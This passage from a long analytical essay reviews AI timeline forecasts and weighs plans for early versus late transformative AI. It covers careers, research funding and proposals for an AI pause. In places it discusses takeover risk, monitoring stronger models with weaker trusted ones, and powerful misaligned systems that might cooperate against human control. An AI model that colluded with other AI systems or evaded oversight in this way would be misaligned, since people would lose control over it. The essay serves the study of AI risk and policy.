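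Agreement among the people who revised their dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them were reacting to the same METR report. If that report overstates the acceleration, they share its error. Ord's argument also treats the experts as roughly equal. A good record could justify giving some of them more weight, and enough forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to look for such a record.

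### How forecasts from the past 18 months fared

In October 2026, Todd compared recent forecasts, including his own, with what had happened and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and they did so slightly.

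| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
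| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054. Todd: 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

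Forecasters made their worst misses in mathematics. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially with one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly, and AI did so within a year of the panel's report. One event with a 6% chance doesn't prove the forecast was bad, but the surveyed researchers were wrong by almost three decades.

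Another set of forecasts did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded survey forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, they predicted 88%, and the result was 81%. These one-year forecasts were reasonably accurate, so Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong.

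Some forecasts that looked wrong may still prove accurate. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes, which made the forecast look far too low. But the best published figure was still about three hours in September, so the forecast may turn out to be right. For Todd's forecast of six hours to be right, that figure would have to double in the last few months of the year.

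The same applies to Cotra. In January she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Within two months METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's published figure in November for the best public models was up to 27 hours, which is close to her January forecast and far from her revised one. Her revision may still have been right about what the models can do, because METR had changed its tasks in between and she had warned that it might struggle to measure such long horizons.

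Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that what they predict will happen in six months has tended to happen in six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five, four of which missed because they predicted change too soon. One of the four, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, fits Todd's rule, since coding agents became widely useful a few months later. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 is years late. Five forecasts chosen for their boldness can't establish how reliable any group of forecasters is, but they show that forecasts can also fail by being too early.

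Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks may not be as wrong about transformative AI. Most of their large misses were in mathematics and programming, which have checkable answers and where AI improves quickly in both the fast and the long scenario. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

The record also gives little reason to favour one group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.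 Neither rule would have predicted that the trend in AI would steepen in 2024, but extending the new trend afterwards would have given Todd a more accurate forecast than his compromise did.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how far each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and found in February that overall progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Preliminary results raised this to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a range of 70–90%. The result depends partly on how they combine the numbers. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%.

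Software benchmarks lagged the most. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, making less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, slightly at first and then by a lot. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario.

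In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress since its publication in April 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75% they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028, and at 90% from early 2027 to spring 2028. These dates assume the pace stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to push the 65% range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

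A pace below 100% does not make the scenario a failed forecast, because 2027 was never the whole team's median. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years, and that one author's median had already moved later by publication. He also says a scenario cannot simply describe the most likely event of each month, because that would leave out drastic events that are unlikely in any one month but likely over a longer period. For example, an event with a 3% chance of happening each month has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years.

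The group's mathematical model did worse. Even Kokotajlo's August version gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. Suppose a reader had been 90% confident in the model and thought a speed-up that large had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. If the new estimate is correct, that reader's confidence should fall to about 47%. If the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, the model was more accurate than it now appears.

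The estimate also reversed one of the February grades. AI's contribution to research had been among the items running behind *AI 2027*, but by November Lifland and colleagues considered it five months ahead.

### Why single dates are unstable

In 2023, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was 2027. By the start of 2026, he did not expect even an automated coder, a much easier milestone, until late 2029. He then moved his forecast earlier three times in a row.

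| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November, both expected a higher milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. Lifland's date had moved by more than four years in ten months. METR thinks the acceleration that persuaded him could plausibly be as low as 1.3x.

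Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because then they should have made it already. Three revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of this mistake, since that happens a quarter of the time by chance. Mowshowitz suspects that people were slow to accept evidence they already had, in which case the dates in their earlier forecasts were too late. Tadepalli suspects that people react more strongly to signs of acceleration than to evidence against it, such as Google DeepMind catching up with its rivals without showing comparable automation of its research. If so, the dates in the most recent forecasts are too early.

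*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) asks whether the earlier dates researchers now give in surveys reflect real learning or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 survey of researchers gave 2047, and LEAP's experts gave 2050 in 2026, so both placed it 24 years away. The surveys had different definitions and respondents, but forecasters who were steadily learning that AGI was closer would probably have given a shorter wait after three years of rapid progress.

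The chance of arrival within a fixed period is easier to interpret than a median arrival date. In the earlier illustration, raising the starting yearly chance from 10% to 18% moved the median from the eleventh year to the fourth and raised the chance of arrival within four years from 34% to 55%. Someone deciding whether to start a four-year project would find those percentages more useful than the median dates.

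## What each scenario changes for careers, research, money and policy

Slow plans won't finish in time if transformative AI arrives early. A later arrival gives them enough time, but they may then have to work in a world very unlike today's. Ord's Forethought essay covers both problems, and planners tend to overlook the second.

### The world a late plan would face

Ord compares transformative AI arriving in 2028 with it arriving in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably still have the same president, and the same companies and technologies would still lead. By 2035 all of that could have changed, and he points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago.

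The left-hand column below lists changes he considers possible. The right-hand column gives an example of a plan that each would weaken.

| Possible change by 2035 | Plan it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Americans have twice elected a new government, and the country may be in a very different state | Influence built on friendships with today's officials |
| A burst bubble has ruined the companies that led in 2026 | Voluntary promises from Anthropic or OpenAI |
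| Export controls have pushed China into building its own chip industry, or China has invaded Taiwan | A treaty that relies on American control of the chip supply |
| Unemployment is above 10% and the public has strong feelings about AI | A modest bill designed to get through today's Congress |
| Developers have replaced the core methods of AI | Safety techniques that work only on current models |

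Ord concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be more open to proposals that could not succeed today and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments. He also concludes that they should spend less time following daily news about who is ahead.

### Careers

Someone who expects AI to take over research in 2027 needs a job that produces results within months. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests that the median date for superintelligence may now be early 2028. If the leading company has not solved alignment by then, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to 12 months. Jurkovic therefore advises people without technical skills to press AI companies to slow down voluntarily, or to lobby California for a law or an executive order. Jurkovic recommends lobbying Washington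 only after an AI incident about ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that cannot produce results in time.

This advice suits people who already have contacts and experience. A first-year student is unlikely to become an effective lobbyist in Sacramento by next summer. If the outcome depends on the next 12 months, most beginners will have little influence on it whatever they do, so they lose little by preparing for scenarios in which they have time.

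A stall favours the slow options on Ord's list, such as a PhD, a major career change, or years of working up through a government department. Faster options usually achieve more within three years, but slow ones can eventually achieve far more. For example, Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to charity, has more than 10,000 members seventeen years later.

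Ord also estimates how much value a slow project loses to the risk of early AI. A book takes about five years from the first plan to real influence, and he thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Todd thinks early AI is more likely, and on his probabilities the book would keep a little under half its value, so it would have to be about twice as good as a project that has its effect immediately. Ord thinks differences that large are common. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time.

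A degree differs from a book because its value builds up over a whole career. Suppose someone can either work for 25 years from now, or study for five years and then work for 20. If AI never arrived, studying would be worthwhile only if it made each later year of work at least 1.25 times as valuable. Now suppose AI has a 15% chance of arriving in each of the next four years and 4% a year after that, as in the earlier illustration, and that only work done before it arrives counts. Each later year would then need to be about 1.5 times as valuable, so the risk of early AI weakens the case for a degree by less than one might expect. But this calculation treats every year of work as equally important, and someone who thinks 2027 matters far more than 2037 should require a bigger gain from studying.

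In either scenario, training that produces something useful along the way is safer than training whose whole reward comes at the end. If transformative AI arrives early, a doctoral student who publishes a study of current models every year loses much less than one who spends five years on a single theory.

### Research

If transformative AI arrives early, the most useful research is work that companies can apply to their next model or two. Jurkovic wants outside researchers to measure how fast AI is improving, how much AI research is done by AI and how companies divide their compute, because a pause in development would depend on those measurements. Other researchers should investigate incidents and hidden capabilities from inside the companies, or work on controlling the first AI systems that do research.

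In an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he expects current methods to help for the next few generations of models by grading their work better and fixing models that exploit flaws in the grading. But he doesn't think any single approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

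If he is right, a human team in 2027 would do better to prepare what AI systems will need than to start a ten-year research programme that AI might soon finish in weeks. The team could write precise statements of the problem and develop reliable ways to tell a sound solution from a merely persuasive one.

A stall makes foundational research and new fields much more valuable. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Ord did not know what "AI governance" meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. But research meant for a late arrival of transformative AI should not depend too heavily on how today's models work, because developers may be building different kinds of models by the time anyone needs it.

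In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) proposes further research on the AI Futures Project's plan for a long delay, but notes that many of the topics matter only if the world slows AI massively. Researchers who choose one of those topics are betting on that delay.

Measuring what AI companies are doing is the safest choice because it is useful in both scenarios. If transformative AI arrives early, a pause will require trustworthy figures. If progress stalls, the same figures will show the stall, which would otherwise take years to become obvious.

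### Money

Donors face the same choice as students, except that unspent money earns interest. A simple model shows when it pays to wait. Suppose savings grow by a fraction r each year after inflation, the chance of transformative AI arriving during the year is h, and savings are useless once it has arrived. Waiting a year is then worthwhile only if:

(1 + r) × (1 − h) > 1

If h is 16%, roughly what Todd's figures imply for the next three years, savings would have to grow more than 19% a year to beat spending now. If h is 4%, the threshold is 4.2%. A donor who earns 5% a year would therefore do better to spend now in the first case and save in the second.

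In the model, every pound does equal good, but in practice the best projects get funded first, so later grants achieve less. Suppose instead that quadrupling spending only doubles what it achieves, that early work helps whenever AI arrives, and that a donor can either spend money now or invest it at 5% for five years. The best split then depends on how likely AI is to arrive before the donor spends the invested money.

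| Chance that AI arrives first | Spend now | Keep in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 45% |
| 40% | 69% | 31% |
| 60% | 83% | 17% |

Even a donor who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive early should save some money, because the last grants made in a rush to spend everything would be poor. A donor with only a small share of the field's money should look at what others are doing instead, since the best use of one more donation may be to save it when everyone else is spending fast, or to spend it now when they are saving.

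Early arrival favours grants to organisations that can use money this year, such as those that already test models or advise governments. A stall favours scholarships, endowments and new institutions. If the stall began with a crash in AI investment, it could also cause a funding crisis in AI safety, because donors who made their money in AI would lose much of it just as the field needed support for another decade. A reserve meant for a stall should therefore not consist of shares in AI companies.

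### Policy if AI may arrive within a year or two

Lifland and colleagues argue that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, companies should immediately stop or substantially slow their most advanced work. Ideally, the whole industry would pause, and governments would then negotiate an international agreement. They believe companies are not on track to align such a system. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps its weights, the learned numbers in a finished model.

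Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but speaks for himself, reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about security:

1. Developers may build superintelligence within a year, and at some point in the process they may lose control of their models. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.
2. If the models start to behave dangerously, developers will want to stop.
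3. Stopping will not help much if someone has stolen the weights or the research secrets, because the thief can carry on.
4. Companies should therefore stop improving their algorithms until they can protect both.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of this research, "I think they should stop that right now." He emphasizes security because it preserves the option of a later pause. Better security is also useful on its own, so a government that rejects steps 1 and 4 still has reason to pay for it.

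In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. But Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

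*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day waiting period, and it is delaying a pretraining run.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
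| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer waiting period are also generous, because they assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, the largest delay in the table is five months, while Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. The United States does not lead China by that much, so he thinks an international deal is necessary. He would have American companies pause first, partly to convince China that the offer was serious. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have them resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind.

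In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each country knows that others could destroy its computing power if it cheated. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the scenario in their launch post as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government does what they recommend.

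In the scenario, published in July, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal, so the plan's 2029 agreement comes just in time. By November, the same group expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. On that forecast, a 2029 agreement would be too late, so the group now wants companies to pause before governments negotiate a deal.

### Objections to a pause

In September, Dwarkesh Patel responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for an immediate halt by asking, "Pause to do what?" He also argued that a pause could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Christiano's proposal is a better answer to Patel's question than a general halt, because it gives companies a specific task and ends when they complete it. The pause may still last a long time, since companies would have to be able to withstand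 a determined government.

Enforcing a pause is harder to defend. At a November conference, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in AI training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). David Krueger of the University of Montreal would enforce a pause through AI chips. He argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) that American voters want a pause on AI itself.

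Chips are a good target at first because so few companies make them and the largest training runs need enormous data centres. Enforcement would get harder over time. If researchers kept improving algorithms threefold a year, a model that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a pause would need about 11,000 after two years and about 400 after five. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and Hodak's objection would become stronger. A long pause therefore has to restrict research as well as hardware, as Christiano's would.

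wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, objects that a pause would last too long. On this view, fast progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be very hard to revive, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period of low funding and little progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. Earlier the same month, Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, had argued that people were unlikely to abandon such a useful technology for an extremely long time. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

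Both could be right about the timing. If a pause ended the growth in spending, AI might face the two decades of slow compute growth that Nesov calculated, but not a permanent halt. A pause could therefore cause the stall that Todd expects if AI fails to sustain its own progress. Whether that would be good or bad depends mainly on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence would be.

Others would accept a pause, but not yet. Erdil told Patel he thinks it is too early, though he and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a workable plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. The post *AI pause: the case for ASAP* lists four reasons people give for waiting. They say that today's models are not dangerous, and that more advanced ones would help more with safety research during the pause. They also say that the public may tolerate only a few months of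 a pause, and could turn against AI safety altogether if nothing bad seemed likely to happen.

The post finds all four questionable. The plan to wait for the last safe moment works only if somebody recognises that moment. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and could not tell whether progress had sped up by 1.3x or 3x. Christiano doubts that companies' risk assessment is good enough to show when things start to go wrong. The worry about public patience is harder to dismiss. If AI was about to stall anyway, a pause in 2027 would achieve little, and its supporters would have used up goodwill that they might need in 2035.

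People now use "pacing" for such different proposals that agreement on it means little. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that several AI executives have endorsed a coordinated slowdown, while others resent the idea that companies cannot ensure safety on their own. The policy analyst Dean Ball signed an open letter in favour of pacing, but he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", as quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz). Lifland wants a slowdown lasting many years.

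### Policy if AI takes longer

A stall gives legislatures time to pass ordinary laws and regulators time to hire people who understand the technology. Laws written for a late arrival of transformative AI should not name particular companies or fix a permanent limit on training compute, since both could be out of date within a few years. A law can instead give an agency the power to revise the limit.

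Ord warns governments not to use expert disagreement as an excuse to pick the date they like best, as he expects some ministers will. He compares these ministers to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may not do so until AI has arrived, when only crude emergency measures will be left.

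Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a compromise in *Import AI 405* (2025). He had so far supported only measures that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived:

- independent organisations that test and measure AI
- government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- more chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- better security at the leading AI companies.

Clark admitted that these would almost certainly not be enough if AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. More chips and power could even bring that date forward, so they fit poorly with a pause and belong on the list only for people who want AI to advance quickly.

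### Public claims

People who expect AI to transform the world within two years but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish leave everyone else with no time to prepare. Jurkovic's plan cannot work unless they speak up, because companies and legislators won't take drastic steps against a danger nobody describes to them. Grace thinks colleagues exaggerate the risk of involving the public.

Public warnings about AI also carry risks. Clark wanted to be more open about his belief that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, but he worried about basing policy on it. He wrote that if campaigners dramatise a danger that fails to appear, their audience will take the next warning less seriously. A vivid account of how someone might misuse AI could also inspire people to try it.

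Ord expects this to happen to some extent in 2027. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, though its authors never intended it as one. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". The newest forecasts carry the same risk. Even if Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is exactly right, there is a two-in-three chance that it will not exist by November 2027. If it doesn't, many people who saw only the headline "We could be 12 months away" will think he was wrong.

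Speakers can reduce this risk by giving several probabilities instead of a single year. Ord does this with an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, which gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who has heard all four figures will not think the forecast has failed if transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2028. Forecasters can also say in advance which results would lead them to push their dates back. A revision in 2028 will sound much less like an excuse if they described the test in 2026.

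### Work on pandemics and other long-term risks

People who work on pandemics, nuclear war or climate change have to judge whether AI will make their work obsolete. If powerful AI arrives early, it could make a pandemic more likely, because it might lead to new weapons of mass destruction, which 80,000 Hours lists among its possible consequences. It could also produce better vaccines within months. Early arrival is therefore more a reason to speed up work on defences that help soon, such as stockpiles of protective masks, than a reason to leave the field.

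For a project that pays off only after 2035, a rough formula gives the share of its value that remains:

share kept = (1 − p) + p × s

Here p is the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project pays off, and s is the fraction of the project's value that would survive its arrival, averaged over good and disastrous outcomes. On Todd's probabilities, p is about 70%. If AI would make the results worthless, the project keeps 30% of its value, so it should continue only if it is more than three times as good as the best quick alternative. If half the value would survive, the project keeps 65% and needs to be only about 1.5 times as good. On the LEAP experts' much later dates, the project keeps about 80% of its value even if AI would make the results worthless.

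The answer therefore depends as much on the kind of project as on the forecast. A 12-year programme of laboratory research on a universal flu vaccine would lose most of its value if advanced AI could repeat the work quickly and cheaply, so someone who trusts Todd's figures should probably move to a faster project. Installing better air filtration in hospitals would hold its value better, because construction takes years even with excellent AI and people will still need clean air afterwards. International agreements on dangerous pathogens may also keep much of their value, because trust between governments takes time to build.

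Only the remaining cost of a nearly finished project matters, so a team two years from a result should usually complete it even if it would not start the same project today. Before dropping a project, a funder should check whether a smaller version could produce useful results by 2029. A vaccine programme, for instance, might release its data and methods each year so that researchers or AI systems could use them long before the vaccine was ready.

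### Plans that work in both scenarios

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

Resilience comes closest to passing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It includes anything that helps people withstand and recover from an attack or accident, such as up-to-date software and hospitals that can work without their computers. These measures help as soon as they are in place, and they protect against harm caused by people as well as by AI.

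Resilience has limits in the early scenario, though. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan accepts that his approach assumes defenders can use stronger AI to improve their protection step by step, and will get a clear warning if this is failing. The other speaker doubts this assumption because powerful misaligned systems might cooperate against human control instead of keeping each other in check, and well-protected hospitals would be of limited use against that.

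| Plan | If 2027 is decisive | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign for a pause by mid-2027 | Could matter more than anything else | Fails unless the campaigners have a later goal, such as a permanent law |
| *AI 2040*, with a deal in 2029 | Too late unless governments act sooner | Can follow its own timetable |
| Better security for model weights | Helps if companies finish the most urgent parts within months | Stays useful, but needs constant renewal |
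| Independent evaluators inside companies | Can report now, since Anthropic already has them | Gain experience that a later law can build on |
| Foundational research with no early results | Fails | Could be among the most valuable work of all |
| Hospitals and software that can withstand attacks | Help against misuse and accidents, but much less against a takeover | Stay useful |

The test suits a large funder, a government or the field as a whole better than one person's career, for which it is too strict. A lobbyist who works only on a pause fails half of it, as does a mathematician who works only on theory, but a community with both passes more of it than one in which everybody does a little of each. None of them can yet pass the half that concerns 2027 except by gaining time. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that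 year.

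## How to divide effort between the two scenarios

A community that prepares for both early arrival and a stall still has to decide how much money and time to give each. Dividing them by probability alone would ignore how much good the effort could do. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who founded Giving What We Can with Ord, use a rule that includes both:

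weight of a scenario = probability × leverage

*Leverage* is how much good a given effort does if a scenario happens. Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance and later arrival 70%, and a year of someone's work would do three times as much good in the early case. Multiplying probability by leverage gives weights of 0.9 for early arrival and 0.7 for later arrival, so early arrival deserves more of the effort even though it is less likely. A scenario whose outcome nobody can influence gets no weight, however likely it is.

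### Why early arrival may offer more leverage

If AI takes over research in 2027, most people who might eventually have worked on its risks will not have started, so those who have will make up a larger share of the total effort. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that for some projects this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that AI that arrives early is also easier to plan for, because the world will have changed less.

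The risk of an AI takeover is probably higher too. MacAskill and Taylor think the most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, which works less well when capabilities jump. However, they note that today's models pick up a good understanding of human values from human writing, which may make them safer than whatever replaces them.

Work does not always help most in the scenario with the higher risk. Delaney points out that people who think disaster is unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from transformative AI arriving unusually early, and should concentrate on that scenario. People who think disaster is very likely may do better to work on late arrival, because humanity has a real chance of avoiding it there.

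One simple model produces both conclusions. Suppose a given effort improves the odds of avoiding a takeover by the same factor in every scenario. If the effort is small, it lowers the probability of a takeover by an amount proportional to:

p × (1 − p)

Here p is the risk beforehand. The product is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when a takeover is almost impossible or almost certain.

| Illustration: takeover risk if AI arrives early | Takeover risk if it arrives late | Leverage of early arrival relative to late |
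|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.2 |

Christiano's estimates fit the first row best. He gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and puts the risk of takeover over the same period at about 10%, which implies a risk of roughly 30% if it arrives. Someone much more pessimistic about takeover could accept all his dates and still put most of their effort into the scenario where superintelligence arrives later.

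Delaney finds the case for early arrival slightly stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of a forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is around the start of 2029 on Todd's figures and in the mid-2040s on the LEAP experts'. The rule moves everyone's planning date earlier, but people with different forecasts will still have very different plans.

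### What more time would add

MacAskill and Taylor accept that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but think the choice depends on much more than that. They compare three dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. With more time, the people who work on AI risk could save money, train colleagues and understand the problem better. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, where much of the AI safety field began, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources two to six times.

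This growth is worth less than it seems. If each doubling of the field's effort achieves about as much as the last, the good a donation does depends on its share of the total. A donation that grows sixfold while the field grows sixfold then does about as much good as it would have done at the start. Waiting does more good only for people whose resources grow faster than everyone else's, such as students at the beginning of their careers. If governments join in on a large scale, even these people's share may shrink.

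Better understanding of the dangers is a stronger reason to expect effort to achieve more later. MacAskill and Taylor note that researchers have analysed some of the main dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the past few years. In ten more years, researchers might find much better ways to prevent these dangers.

### The value of avoiding a takeover

MacAskill and Taylor's most original point concerns what happens if AI does not take over. They separate two kinds of benefit:

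takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × probability of no takeover

Work on alignment mainly has the first kind of impact. Work to prevent a coup by people who control AI mainly has the second.

To compare the value of the future across the three dates, each of them estimated the chance that humanity would clear each of four hurdles, given that it had cleared the earlier ones and that AI had not taken over. They assumed nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible.

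| Chance of clearing each hurdle | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
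| They reason well and can bargain with people who hold other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four, multiplied together | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's first row shows how the considerations can cancel out. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. China gets a 10% chance, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it gains the advantage. The combined risk is about 24%. For 2035, Taylor lowers the American coup risk to 10%, because AI probably improves more slowly and institutions have had longer to prepare. But China's chance of gaining the advantage rises to 30%, so the combined risk is still about 20%.

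If AI does not take over, the future is worth 29% more by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's, if advanced AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The published note gives the product of Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 as 0.14, but it is nearly 0.16. Correcting this lowers Taylor's estimate of how much more the future is worth with arrival in 2035 than in 2045 from 93% to 75%.

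MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well pass this test, and should concentrate on early arrival. They doubt that funders pass it, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. With more time, funders could build up organisations gradually. They could perhaps also hire AI workers, if there were a long period when AI was about as capable as people and still under control. Each new AI worker would be as good as the last, which is rarely true of new hires in a fast-growing human team.

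MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that work with trajectory impact plan for around 2045. Such work matters only if AI does not take over, and they think a takeover is less likely if transformative AI arrives late. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% in the early case and 80% in the late one, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case. But the AI safety community has unusually close ties to today's leading companies, and it could lose that influence if a government or a Chinese company took the lead. MacAskill and Taylor therefore don't know whether people could improve the future more or less in the late case.

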